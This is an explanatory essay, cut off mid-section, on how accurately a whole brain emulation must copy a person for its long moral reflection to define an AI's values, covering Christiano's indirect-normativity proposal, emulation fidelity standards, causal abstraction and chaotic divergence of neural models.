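# How accurate a brain emulation must be for its moral reflection to count as the original person's

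## Defining values by what an emulated person would conclude

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a computer model that works as the brain does. Nobody has yet done this for a human being, but some writers on artificial intelligence propose to define what a powerful AI should value as whatever a chosen person would conclude if they were emulated on a computer and left to think for a very long time.

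No emulation would match its original exactly, so this kind of definition needs a standard for how much an emulation can err or simplify before its conclusions stop being the original person's. The source person is the human whose brain the emulation copies. Her reflection is the extended reasoning in which she revises her moral beliefs in light of arguments, cases and facts, and the verdict is the resulting moral conclusion. Fidelity is how closely the emulation matches her on some stated measure, and the fidelity threshold is the lowest fidelity at which the emulation's verdict still counts as hers.

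### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) contrasts it with "simulation". An emulation reproduces the internal causes of a system's outward results, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation need only reproduce the results. A program trained on someone's letters to write convincing new ones is a simulation of the letter-writer, and it may contain nothing that corresponds to her memories or her temper. A program that lets a new computer run an old computer's software is an emulator, because it tracks the bits in the old machine's memory and what the processor does to them. It leaves out the voltages, which make no difference to the software.

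Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. A system's state x(t) changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original if, in addition, F = f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then agree because the two systems work alike internally, without anyone tuning the output function to fit. This standard is too strict for brains, since chaotic dynamics would eventually make even an excellent copy diverge from the original. They therefore suggest a weaker test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

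The difference between imitating a person's answers and reproducing the mechanism behind them matters for values because a long reflection would take her beyond the situations in which anyone has observed her. Records of her past answers to moral questions can confirm a simulation's accuracy only on similar questions. If a model reproduces her mechanism, there is some reason to expect it to continue reasoning as she would.

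Emulation has a further attraction. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, it requires a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, and comparatively little understanding of what the whole is doing. Engineers could in principle emulate a person's moral reasoning without any theory of moral reasoning. (They would still need some understanding of the brain's functions, if only to know which data to collect and whether the result was working.)

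### Indirect normativity

Indirect normativity is an approach to giving an AI good values by specifying a process that would work them out, instead of listing them. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Listing values directly is difficult because words such as "happiness" and "fairness" need definitions, which need further definitions, until everything is expressed as operations a computer can carry out. People also disagree about which values to list.

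*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares having an indirectly defined goal to wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs. The aim is to give her whatever she needs, which is definite even though the helper does not know what it is. The helper acts on a best guess and tries to learn more. An AI with an indirectly defined goal would be in the same position with its own values.

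### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the idea a form that a machine could in principle follow literally in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), a post on his blog Ordinary Ideas. He wrote that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, though he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

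The definition starts from data about a real person, chiefly measurements of her brain and records of her behaviour. A rule then picks out a mathematical model of her. *Superintelligence 21* summarises the rule as taking the simplest system that would match the data, where "simplest" means roughly the shortest computer program that produces the data. Nobody has to write or find this program, because an instruction to search through all programs and keep the shortest one that fits is well defined even if no computer could finish the search. The proposal therefore requires good data about the person, but not the technology to emulate her.

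The rule has a hazard that Christiano himself had described a year earlier, in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011). He warned that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will essentially consist of that description. The search would then yield the laws of physics and nothing specific to the person.

The person's environment is an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory. This computer is the easy part to specify, because mathematicians defined such a machine, the Turing machine, in the 1930s. The emulated person can use it to make her surroundings pleasant, copy herself, emulate colleagues, and build whatever tools or institutions she thinks the work requires.

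*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of the scheme, describes the emulated brain as spending centuries on the nature of the good. Early readers of the proposal saw many ways this could go wrong. A person isolated with a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill and answer out of spite. With unlimited computing power, she could also distract herself endlessly, even by stimulating her own pleasure directly. Small early decisions about what world to build could shape everything after. A community of copies and colleagues might limit some of these problems, but one person would first have to organise it while keeping her own values steady. A perfect emulation would face these risks as much as a poor one, because the original person might go wrong in the same way under the same conditions, and so reach a bad verdict that was still truly hers.

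The emulated person's reflection ends in an output, which the AI takes as its goal. Summaries usually describe this output as a utility function, a rule that scores possible worlds by how good they are. In the formal version, it is a single number that the AI tries to maximize. The emulated person can get the effect of a utility function by writing a program that calculates the number from what the AI does, and she can write this program after doing the philosophy.

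### A goal that nobody has to compute

The AI can act without first running this emulation for centuries, because it can form well-founded beliefs about what the verdict would be. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to count. A mathematician can still estimate that number immediately, using a theorem that gives the approximate density of primes. Similarly, if ordinary people can tell that a humane person would not, after long thought, favour torturing everyone, then an AI that reasons as well as they do can tell this too, and can act on it from the start.

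How much an AI could work out in this way is disputed. One early reader imagined a definition that replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash of it (a short fingerprint from which nobody can in practice recover the original) and an instruction to recover the data by trying every possibility. This definition would still single out the same person and the same verdict. Human readers would still know that torture scores badly, but an AI with only the definition could not. The brain data in plain form might be nearly as opaque to an AI of modest power. The reply was that the AI is not confined to the definition, since it can notice that people predict one another rather well and can learn their models by watching or asking them. That seems right for cases as clear as torture, but it is much less reassuring for the questions that the centuries of reflection were supposed to help answer.

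The AI's guess about what the emulation would conclude can become more accurate as the AI learns more. But the emulation's conclusion may still differ from the one the original person would have reached. Learning more doesn't reduce this difference, because the AI is learning about the emulation's conclusion.

The analogy of the friend breaks down here, because someone who wants to help a friend but misunderstands her will sooner or later hear from her that the help is not what she needed. In Christiano's definition, the model takes the friend's place. If the search settles on a model slightly more impatient than the source person, or slightly less moved by pity, the AI's goal is whatever that model would conclude. If the source person is alive and protests, her protest counts only as evidence about how the model would think. The emulated person would also have trouble catching the error,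 because she would be checking her judgment with that same altered judgment.

Other designs leave more room for correction than a permanently fixed definition of values, which has to be accurate enough at the start. *Superintelligence 21* quotes Christiano's newer proposal for "approval-directed" agents, in which an AI picks whichever action a human overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. The AI still relies on a forecast of someone's reflection, but it forecasts the judgment of one action at a time, and the overseer can be a living person who sees what happens next.

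### Where the copy can depart from the person

Sandberg and Bostrom divide emulation into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model. Each stage can fail to preserve the person in a different way.

Scanning a brain introduces measurement error. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* mostly considers methods that cut a preserved brain into pieces small enough to image and then match up the severed fibres on either side of each cut. The thinnest fibres are around 50 nanometres across, and the consensus at the report's workshop was that a scan would need to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. According to the report, distortion, noise and occasional data loss are unavoidable, and software has to estimate what is missing. Some of these errors will be random and tend to cancel out over very many connections. Some could be bias, which shifts the measurements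 in the same direction every time, as would happen if a stain regularly missed one type of synapse.

Every model leaves out detail below some level and treats it as irrelevant. Whether it can do so depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A physicist can ignore the individual atoms in a laser because a few large-scale quantities determine its overall behaviour. Turbulent water lacks this separation, so the calculation has to include its small eddies. If brains resembled turbulence at every scale, emulation would be impossible. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants guessed that a sufficient level lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also include the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. They were estimating what a working emulation needs, and a working emulation might still disagree with the original person about ethics.

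Simplification is more worrying than noise in the scan, because whatever a simplified model omits is missing throughout the reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which suggests leaving hunger out of the model. Yet the capacity for hunger seems to help people feel for others who suffer, which suggests including it, perhaps with a rule against making decisions while hungry. The essay concludes that each such choice about what to include is an ethical decision that looks like a technical one. This is true if the choice affects the verdict, but the essay allows that it might not, and that thinkers who start from different places might all eventually reach the same answer.

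Christiano's version also simplifies the person, because where the data leave a feature undetermined, the rule fills it in with whatever makes the program shortest. The resulting program could omit a disposition that appears only in rare circumstances and leaves little trace in the brain data.

Running the model also introduces errors. A physical computer has faults and rounds its numbers. The hypothetical computer in Christiano's definition has no faults, but the model still advances in small time steps and needs a substitute for the randomness of living cells, so it will diverge from what the original brain would have done. This need not matter much, because brains are noisy, and Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. Over simulated centuries, however, small differences might add up to drift, a gradual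 change in the emulated person's dispositions that no argument or discovery caused.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People often ask whether an emulation would be conscious or whether it would be the same person, but whether its verdict is the source person's verdict is a different question. Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness and personal identity as separate success criteria. A "mind emulation" has subjective experiences of the kind the original brain would have had. A "personal identity emulation" is a continuation of the original mind, one the source person would be rational to care about as she does her own future. They set both criteria aside as poorly understood, and remark that it is not obvious how these two relate to the more measurable ones.

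An emulation's verdict could be faithful even if the emulation were neither conscious nor the same person as the original. If it had no experiences but still took every consideration into account and reached the conclusion the original person would have reached, the AI would have the right goal. Consciousness would matter only if some part of moral reasoning cannot work without it, and then its absence should show in the conclusions. Two copies running side by side cannot both be numerically the same person as the original, yet both may reach her conclusions. Nor does being the same person guarantee the same verdict, since someone whose character has changed after an injury may still be the same person legally and to her family but judge moral questions quite differently.

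An indirect definition of values needs a criterion that is not on the report's list. The nearest is "individual brain emulation", which requires the emulation's activity to be more similar to the original brain's than to any other brain's, and requires it to retain most of the original person's memories and skills. An emulation could meet this criterion even if its sense of fairness were slightly off, since it would still resemble the original person more than anyone else. A stricter possibility is what the report calls a personalized Turing test, in which people who know the person cannot tell her answers from the emulation's. But they can judge only whether the emulation answers as she would now, because they don't know what she would think after three hundred years.

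Identity does affect the verdict in one respect. Suppose reflection leads the source person to partly selfish values. A perfect emulation of her would reach the same conclusion, but "me" would now refer to the emulation, so the AI may end up serving a hypothetical person instead of a real one. Less selfish people's values could also shift, because someone who works out that she exists only in a hypothetical calculation may well change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter. A better scan would not remove either problem, since both come from the emulation being in a different situation from the source person.

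### Porter's objection

Soon after the proposal appeared, Mitchell Porter, a participant in the online discussion of AI risk, argued that emulating a person was an unnecessary step. He said that emulating a human brain would take a more advanced civilisation than ours, and he expected that non-human AI would most likely exist by the time anyone had the hardware and neuroscience to do it. He compared the plan to tackling global warming by first building a city on the moon whose inhabitants would work on global warming. He also thought the proposal skipped the actual problem, because it assumed one procedure that turns a person into a causal model and another that gets the model to solve ethics, without explaining how either would work.

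Porter wanted researchers themselves to learn from neuroscience how humans make decisions, use decision theory to idealize that procedure by its own standards, and build the result into an AI. If the task were to make an AI friendly to a roundworm, he pointed out, everyone would start by studying how the worm makes decisions, and nobody would think of uploading worms and asking them.

Part of this objection does not apply to Christiano's definition, which doesn't require anyone to build an emulation. A programmer could in principle give the definition to an AI that starts on weak hardware, since the AI only has to reason about what the computation would produce. The more substantial reply is that Porter's second step, idealizing human decision-making by its own standards, is an unsolved problem. The proposal's defenders did not see how to attack it directly, so they proposed delegating it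 to someone with more time. If powerful AI may arrive before moral philosophy is finished, there is a case for spending the remaining years on avoiding disaster and leaving the philosophy to a person who has centuries. Delegation also commits the designers to less philosophically. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a discussion of a rival design, preferred Christiano's for being more agnostic about meta-ethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

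*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that this approach only postpones the problem, since philosophers agree no more about the right method in ethics than about the answers. The objection has force against anyone who thinks the method is neutral, because somebody must still choose the person, the surroundings and the length of the reflection. But postponing the problem can be worthwhile when the alternative is to settle it hastily and badly.

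Porter's approach also raises the question of fidelity. A decision procedure that researchers extract from brain studies and then tidy up is also a model of human moral thinking, and a much simpler one than an emulation. Its advantage is that people could read and debate it before any AI acted on it.

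## What counts as close enough: brain states, behaviour or conclusions

Every model of a person's moral thinking, from a full emulation to a tidied-up decision procedure, differs from her in some way. Before judging whether a model is close enough, one has to choose what to compare: the internal states of the emulation and the brain, their responses to the same situations, or their conclusions after long reflection. Researchers have proposed standards for brain states and behaviour, but an indirect definition of values depends on the conclusions.

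### Staying close to the brain's state

Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition requires a model that starts within a small distance ε₂ of the brain's state to stay within a tolerance ε₁ of the brain's state at every later time.

An emulation of a chaotic system can't stay within ε₁ of the original for long, because states that start out almost identical diverge until they are no more alike than two states picked at random. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2001 result that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and they think it very plausible that the brain does too. A better scan reduces ε₂, but this only delays the point at which the gap exceeds ε₁, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the states diverge. Over centuries of reflection, every emulation would fail the strict definition, even one that reasoned in exactly the same way as the source person.

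The softer standard, which requires only that errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, avoids this problem. It compares the emulation with the range of histories the brain could have had, instead of the single history it would have had. This is better for moral reflection because, if noise could have led the source person to either of two verdicts, an emulation that reaches one of them has not necessarily gone wrong.

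But the softer standard, which Sandberg and Bostrom only sketch in a footnote, has a gap, because an error smaller than the noise can still change how often each outcome occurs if it always pushes the same way. Suppose the source person's verdict depends on whether the total weight of the considerations on one side exceeds some cut-off. Noise scatters this total in a bell curve, and it exceeds the cut-off in 70 of 100 reruns. An error that always lowers the total by slightly more than half a standard deviation would be well below the noise, but it would make the opposite verdict more likely.

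### Eleven levels of detail

The size of a model's errors depends partly on how much of the brain it represents. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at their 2007 workshop. Each level from 5 to 10 adds something to the one before it. The last column gives their rough estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain.

| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second |
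|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking as high-level information processing, as in early AI programs | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them | no estimate |
| 3 | The average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| 4 | Individual neurons, the electrical pulses (spikes) they send, and the changing state of their connections | 10^18 |
| 5 | Electrical currents, voltages and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 10^22 |
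| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10^26 |
| 8 | The ways proteins combine into complexes | 10^27 |
| 9 | The location of those complexes within the cell | 10^30 |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate |

Emulating a brain at level 6 takes ten million times as much computing power as at level 4. This difference is irrelevant for Christiano's hypothetical computer, but under his definition nobody chooses the level. If a coarse description fits the data well enough, the search for the shortest program may select it.

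In the workshop's informal poll, participants tended to favour levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about high-level models. Two others thought that emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, at least initially, although most of the work could move to levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala's answer depended on the purpose. He thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain required at least level 4, but that capturing everything that ion channels, chemical signals inside cells and random events at synapses contribute to the brain's computations probably required level 6 or finer. Other participants wanted at least level 5 for individual properties.

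These were guesses, and almost two decades later researchers still don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls this a central unresolved question.

All such estimates assume scale separation, meaning that a model can ignore what happens below some level. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the brain might have such a cut-off. One is the synapse, where a simple rule for how signals and connection strengths change might replace the detailed chemistry. Another is the level at which a model could track concentrations instead of single molecules. They think a cut-off at minicolumns, small columns of neurons in the cortex, is less likely.

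Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which seems to count against scale separation. Tiny disturbances can therefore grow into differences in behaviour. This is a problem for levels 1 to 3, which do not represent single neurons, but less so for level 4, which can include the stimulated neuron and follow the consequences. A similar finding about single molecules would be more worrying.

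Whether a cut-off exists also depends on what the model has to predict. A level of detail that reproduces someone's sleep may be too coarse to reproduce their sense of humour. Reproducing their moral verdict might take more detail than either if the verdict depends on subtle dispositions, or less if long reflection tends to correct for small differences.

### Success criteria

Sandberg and Bostrom list nine criteria for success, numbered 1a to 6c. The first three are an inventory of the brain's parts (1a), a complete scan (1b) and a database that combines the two (2). A functional brain emulation (3) runs and shows activity typical of the species, such as being awake or in deep sleep. A species-generic emulation (4) has the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do. An individual brain emulation (5) resembles one particular brain more than any other. The last three criteria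 require the emulation to fill a social role (6a), have subjective experiences (6b) and be a continuation of the original person (6c).

The list has no criterion for the conclusion of a long reflection. Such a criterion would fit naturally as 6d, alongside the other criteria numbered 6. In practice it would draw on criterion 4, because a reflection that lasts for years requires realistic learning and long-term change, and on criterion 5, because the conclusion has to reflect the original person's dispositions.

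But the criterion about verdicts is logically separate from criterion 5. An emulation can meet criterion 5 and still miss her verdict. It could also reach her verdict without meeting criterion 5. If careful reflection leads nearly everyone to the same verdict, an emulation of her neighbour would reach hers too. So would an emulation of her that had lost her school memories and her skill at the piano, provided these played no part in her reasoning. An emulation could therefore meet the criterion about verdicts despite faults her family would find intolerable, or fail it because of faults they would never notice.

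Sandberg and Bostrom expect a sufficiently detailed emulation to meet some or all of the higher criteria automatically. They suggest that simulating every particle in the brain would plausibly be enough. Such a simulation should also meet 6d, at least in the sense of reaching each verdict about as often as the original person would. For emulations at levels 4 to 6, we can only hope for this.

Zanichelli and colleagues have since proposed a more detailed scheme. They distinguish the minimum properties a model needs to count as an emulation from its faithfulness, which they quantify by how well its predictions match measurements of the real organism. They also grade what a model can do on four scales: the complexity of its behaviour, how much of a personality it has, whether it behaves correctly in situations unlike those its builders had data on, and whether it learns over seconds, days or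 years.

A model at the top of the last two scales would be a promising candidate for extended reflection, because reflection raises unfamiliar questions and changes the person doing it. But the scheme has no scale for whether an emulation reaches the same conclusions as the original person. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave out ethics and the preservation of personality, and they note that the field has no standardised way to evaluate emulations even for its own purposes.

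### Fidelity as a profile of test scores

Psychologists already have many ways to measure behaviour, and an emulation could take the same tests as the person. Linssen and Koene (2025) build on this in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, defining fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics correspond to the real person's. They propose measuring it by comparing the two across a large battery of standardised tests. The emulation should match the person's results rather than score highly, so if the person has dyslexia, a faithful emulation should have it too.

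Some of the tests measure how often neurons in the simulated network fire, how regular their spikes are, how strongly the activity of different cells is correlated, and how the network reacts to a stimulus. These tests can reveal purely technical faults. For instance, if a simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons start to fire in unison for no biological reason.

Other tests examine the person. In the n-back test of working memory, someone watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one a set number of places earlier. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how flexibly people change strategy when the feedback changes. Linssen and Koene also mention tests of social understanding, prosocial behaviour, particular personal memories and susceptibility to mystical experiences.

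Several of these tests are relevant to ethics, since someone who has become worse at understanding other people's feelings may well judge moral questions differently. None of them tests a line of moral reasoning that continues for months or years. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient. No standard battery exists, and they say it is unclear which tests overlap, which are missing and what scores would be adequate.

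Small effects can also combine. They describe genetic studies with more than 200,000 participants that linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence, each with a tiny influence, and suggest that small choices in building an emulation could add up in the same way. An emulation might therefore score within the accepted margin on every test and still reason quite differently from the original person over a long argument that draws on all these abilities.

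They also expect uploading itself to change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals, because losing one's body is such a radical change. They see this as a reason to give the first battery of tests immediately after the upload, so that the results show the effects of the new hardware. This is a sensible way to find faults in the emulation. But the later changes are the ones that shape the verdict, and early tests cannot show whether the source person would have changed in the same way in the same situation.

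Linssen and Koene also expect different people to choose different compromises between fidelity and cost. That seems reasonable when someone is choosing an emulation for herself, but if a powerful AI will act on the emulation's verdict, her choice also affects everyone else.

### Predicting the effects of interventions

A test battery covers a limited number of situations, and a long reflection will mostly involve situations outside it. A more general standard could measure how well the emulation predicts what would happen to the person if something changed, for example if she heard a new argument or slept badly. The theory of causal abstraction makes this standard precise.

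A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of other variables. An intervention sets some variables from outside, and the equations then determine the consequences. Suppose we have two models of the same system, one fine and one coarse, and a rule τ that translates fine states into coarse ones. To predict the coarse result of an intervention, we can work out its consequences in the fine model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and work out its consequences in the coarse model. If both methods always give the same answer, the coarse model is an exact abstraction of the fine one. According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), the idea grew out of work on the equivalence of causal models in 2017 and was formally defined in 2018.

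Real models rarely achieve this. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the example of El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific. The fine model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid. The coarse model has one variable each for the overall wind and temperature patterns. Its predictions are useful but only approximate.

To allow for this, Beckers and colleagues choose a measure of distance between coarse states and look at how far apart the two routes end up. In simplified notation, the error is

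d = max over i and u of distance( τ(fine(u, i)), coarse(u′, i′) ),

where i is an intervention, u is the background context in which it happens, and i′ and u′ are their translations into coarse terms. If d is no greater than some number α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α. An error of zero means that the abstraction is exact.

For brain emulation, the brain would be the fine model and the emulation the coarse model. The definitions cover only models without causal loops, so representing the brain's feedback connections would require a separate copy of each variable for every moment. The result depends on several choices that the mathematics does not settle.

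One choice is which interventions to allow. If these include only the arguments, cases and facts that someone might encounter in reflection, an emulation could have no error even if it reacted wrongly to anaesthetics. Another choice is how to measure distance. Beckers and colleagues say this depends on the application, since a researcher can give a variable no weight if she does not care about errors in it. Someone interested only in the verdict could give everything else a weight of zero.

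Another choice is whether to judge the emulation by its worst case. Beckers and colleagues offer alternative measures that average the error over likely contexts, or that give the probability of an error above a certain size. They also note that one coarse intervention can happen in many different ways, and they weight each way by how likely it is. Setting a room to 70°F, for example, could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but heaters don't work like that. "Hearing an argument" is similarly vague, because a person might hear it when rested or exhausted, from a friend or from someone she dislikes. Averaging over the likely ways seems more reasonable than judging the emulation by the strangest one.

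Their approach also shows what is wrong with judging an emulation by its wiring diagram. A common way to compare causal models is to count the pairs of variables whose connection differs. For an emulation, this would mean counting missing or mistaken connections between neurons. Such a count gives every error equal weight, regardless of its effect on the outcome.

One of their results explains why a small error in the brain's state does not guarantee a small error in the verdict. Suppose an emulation always stays within α of the brain's fine state, and what matters is some coarse feature of that state. The error in the coarse feature can then be as large as kα, where k is the largest factor by which converting fine states to coarse features can magnify the difference between two states. For an average temperature, k is small, because an average never changes by more than the largest change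 at any single point. For a yes-or-no verdict, k can be enormous, because two almost identical brain states may give opposite verdicts.

### Three measures of error

An emulation's error can be measured in its state, its behaviour or its verdicts. Error in state is the distance between the emulation's state and the brain's at a given time, with both described at the same level of detail. Error in behaviour is the difference between their responses across a chosen set of situations. Error in verdicts is the difference between how often the emulation and the brain would reach each possible verdict if each ran the same reflection many times with small random differences.

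Total variation distance is a standard measure of this last difference. Let p(v) be the share of the source person's reruns that would end in verdict v, and q(v) the share of the emulation's. The distance is half the sum, over all verdicts, of |p(v) − q(v)|. The sum is halved because it counts each difference twice, once where a verdict gains share and once where others lose it. The result is 0 if each verdict is as common for the emulation as for the person, and 1 if they have no verdicts in common.

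Suppose the source person would conclude A in 70 of 100 reruns and B in the other 30. An emulation that concludes A in 62 and B in 38 is off by ½(0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. An emulation that always concludes A is off by ½(0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30, even though A is her most likely conclusion.

| Emulation | Concludes A | Concludes B | Error in verdicts | Chance that one run agrees with one run of hers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
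| Perfect copy | 70 | 30 | 0 | 58% |
| Slightly off | 62 | 38 | 0.08 | 55% |
| Always A | 100 | 0 | 0.30 | 70% |

The last column shows why we shouldn't judge an emulation by whether it reproduces one particular run. A perfect copy agrees with a single run of the source person only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is as often as she would agree with herself. The emulation that always says A matches her more often, because the best way to match an unpredictable outcome is to guess the more likely answer every time.

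Whether the emulation that always says A is the worst of the three depends on how the definition uses the verdicts. If the AI adopts the verdict of a single run, this emulation has removed the source person's 30% chance of B. If the AI adopts the majority verdict of 100 runs, the difference almost disappears, because A wins practically every time for the source person and about 99% of the time for the emulation at 62 and 38. Someone who considers the B verdicts mere noise might even welcome their removal.

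But the 30% may reflect real ambivalence. If so, an AI that gave each verdict some weight would lose part of her view by ignoring B. The absence of B also suggests that the emulation may have lost whatever consideration sometimes leads her to it. On a question where her views are more evenly balanced, the same loss could change which verdict is most common.

An emulation can have a large error of one kind and little or none of another. Chaos may make its state diverge widely from the brain's without changing how often it reaches each verdict. An emulation that has forgotten how to speak French has an obvious error in behaviour but may have none in its verdicts. Another might behave normally in every test but be slightly less troubled than the source person by distant suffering, which could change its verdicts on how much the rich owe the poor. If the aim is to match the source person's verdicts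 (whether it should be is a separate question), errors in state and behaviour matter mainly as evidence of errors in verdicts.

They are also much easier to observe, since nobody can rerun a person's reflection a hundred times. And the frequencies are not well defined until someone decides what varies between reruns. The source person might conclude A in 70 of 100 reruns if only the noise in her neurons varies, but in 55 if the order in which she meets the arguments varies too. That choice could therefore make the same emulation's error larger or smaller.

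### When an approximate verdict is valid

Total variation distance counts every wrong verdict equally. If two emulations each divert 8 of 100 reruns to a verdict that the source person would never reach, both are off by 0.08, even if one's new verdict gives future people slightly more weight than she would and the other's is that suffering doesn't matter. A measure that counted the second error as worse would need a distance between verdicts, and choosing that distance is a moral judgment.

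Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar difficulty in a discussion with Christiano. Predicting the result of a very long deliberation exactly may be infeasible, so an AI would have to approximate it. But she thought it hard to specify what makes an approximate prediction valid without finding another way to specify the AI's goal. Saying which errors are acceptable requires some knowledge of what is valuable, which the deliberation was supposed to supply. She still thought the approach worth exploring.

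Christiano replied that the AI would not need a separate standard for valid approximations. It would be uncertain what the deliberation would conclude, and would choose the action with the best expected result given that uncertainty. If it could not rule out that the deliberation would condemn some drastic action, it would take that possibility into account. This reply deals well with the AI's uncertainty about the deliberation, but it doesn't address differences between the emulation and the original person.

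In the same discussion, Kosoy also suggested a more relaxed standard, on which a model of someone's values only has to be accurate enough to lead to a very good future instead of a terrible one. This standard makes the circularity less serious. People who disagree about how much weight future generations deserve can still agree that indifference to suffering would be a far worse error than a small change in that weight. They could use such judgments to rank errors roughly before any reflection begins. The ranking would be least reliable on questions where people's present judgments are uncertain or mistaken, which are the ones that most need the reflection.

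## How errors grow over seconds and over simulated centuries

An emulation and the brain it copies would probably be in quite different states within seconds, however good the scan. Over simulated centuries, what the emulated person cares about and how she weighs reasons could also slowly change. Neuroscientists have studied the fast divergence closely, and it threatens her moral verdict less than one might expect. The slow change is more worrying, and the evidence about it is mostly indirect.

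### Exponential divergence

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If the emulation starts at a distance δ from the brain's state, the distance after t seconds is about δe^(λt), where λ (the Lyapunov exponent) is the rate of growth. Let Δ be the distance at which the two states are no more alike than two states picked at random. The time the gap takes to reach this size is

T = ln(Δ/δ)/λ.

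Suppose the initial error is one part in 10^12 of full size and λ is 10 per second. The natural logarithm of 10^12 is about 27.6, and dividing it by λ gives about 2.8 seconds before the emulation stops following the brain's path. A scan a thousand times more accurate would add only about 0.7 seconds. Following the path for a century would require a starting state accurate to about 14 billion decimal places.

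The λ in this example is illustrative, and measured rates vary widely. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collects several estimates. In one network of guinea pig neurons, an error doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In brain activity during an epileptic seizure, doubling takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. An error of one part in 10^12 needs about 40 doublings to reach full size, which would take under half a second at the guinea pig rate and 12 to 20 seconds at the seizure rate. Researchers disagree about whether scalp recordings of normal brain activity show chaos at all, since some kinds of noise look much like it.

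The formula also holds only if every error grows, however small. In some model networks, disturbances below a certain size die out and only larger ones spread. This would help an emulation built from a nearly perfect scan, but a realistic emulation would also make errors large enough to add or remove spikes.

### One extra spike

Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, tested how far the effects of a single spike travel. Their simulated cortex had a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. They took its long-range wiring from a scan of a human brain, its local circuits from the visual cortex of cats, and the responses of its cells from recordings in rats. They switched off all noise, so two runs from the same state would be identical, and added one spike to one neuron in the frontal cortex.

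Extra and missing spikes spread until the activity of every neuron had changed. The two runs took 400 milliseconds on average to differ by one standard deviation. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the type and location of the neuron made no significant difference. A single synaptic input, which is a smaller disturbance than a spike, took longer to spread and often had no effect. Larger networks diverged faster, which suggests that a full-sized human cortex would diverge faster still. But unlike a waking brain, the model had no sensory input.

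Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure how to interpret their result. It might mean that single spikes are too volatile to matter, and that only the statistics of firing do. Or it might mean that every spike helps shape what an animal does at a particular moment. If only the statistics matter, an emulation can get individual spikes wrong without harm. If every spike matters, no emulation will reproduce a person's behaviour moment by moment, though it could still behave as she might have.

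London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, looked for the same amplification in living rats, recording from neurons in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 more among the neurons it connects to, and the firing rate of the local network rose detectably. From this they calculated that amplified disturbances make a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, independently of any stimulus.

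These fluctuations carry no information, and they make the exact timing of spikes unreliable. Neurons could overcome this noise if they received large, sudden jolts of input, but London and colleagues found such jolts to be very rare. They concluded that the cortex probably represents things mainly by how often its neurons fire. That would make emulation easier, because a model can match a firing rate without matching the time of any spike.

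In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) found that precise timing can survive after all, at least briefly. They used a more detailed model of a much smaller piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. The model included several kinds of biological noise. The largest comes from the synapses, which often fail to pass on a spike and sometimes release neurotransmitter without one.

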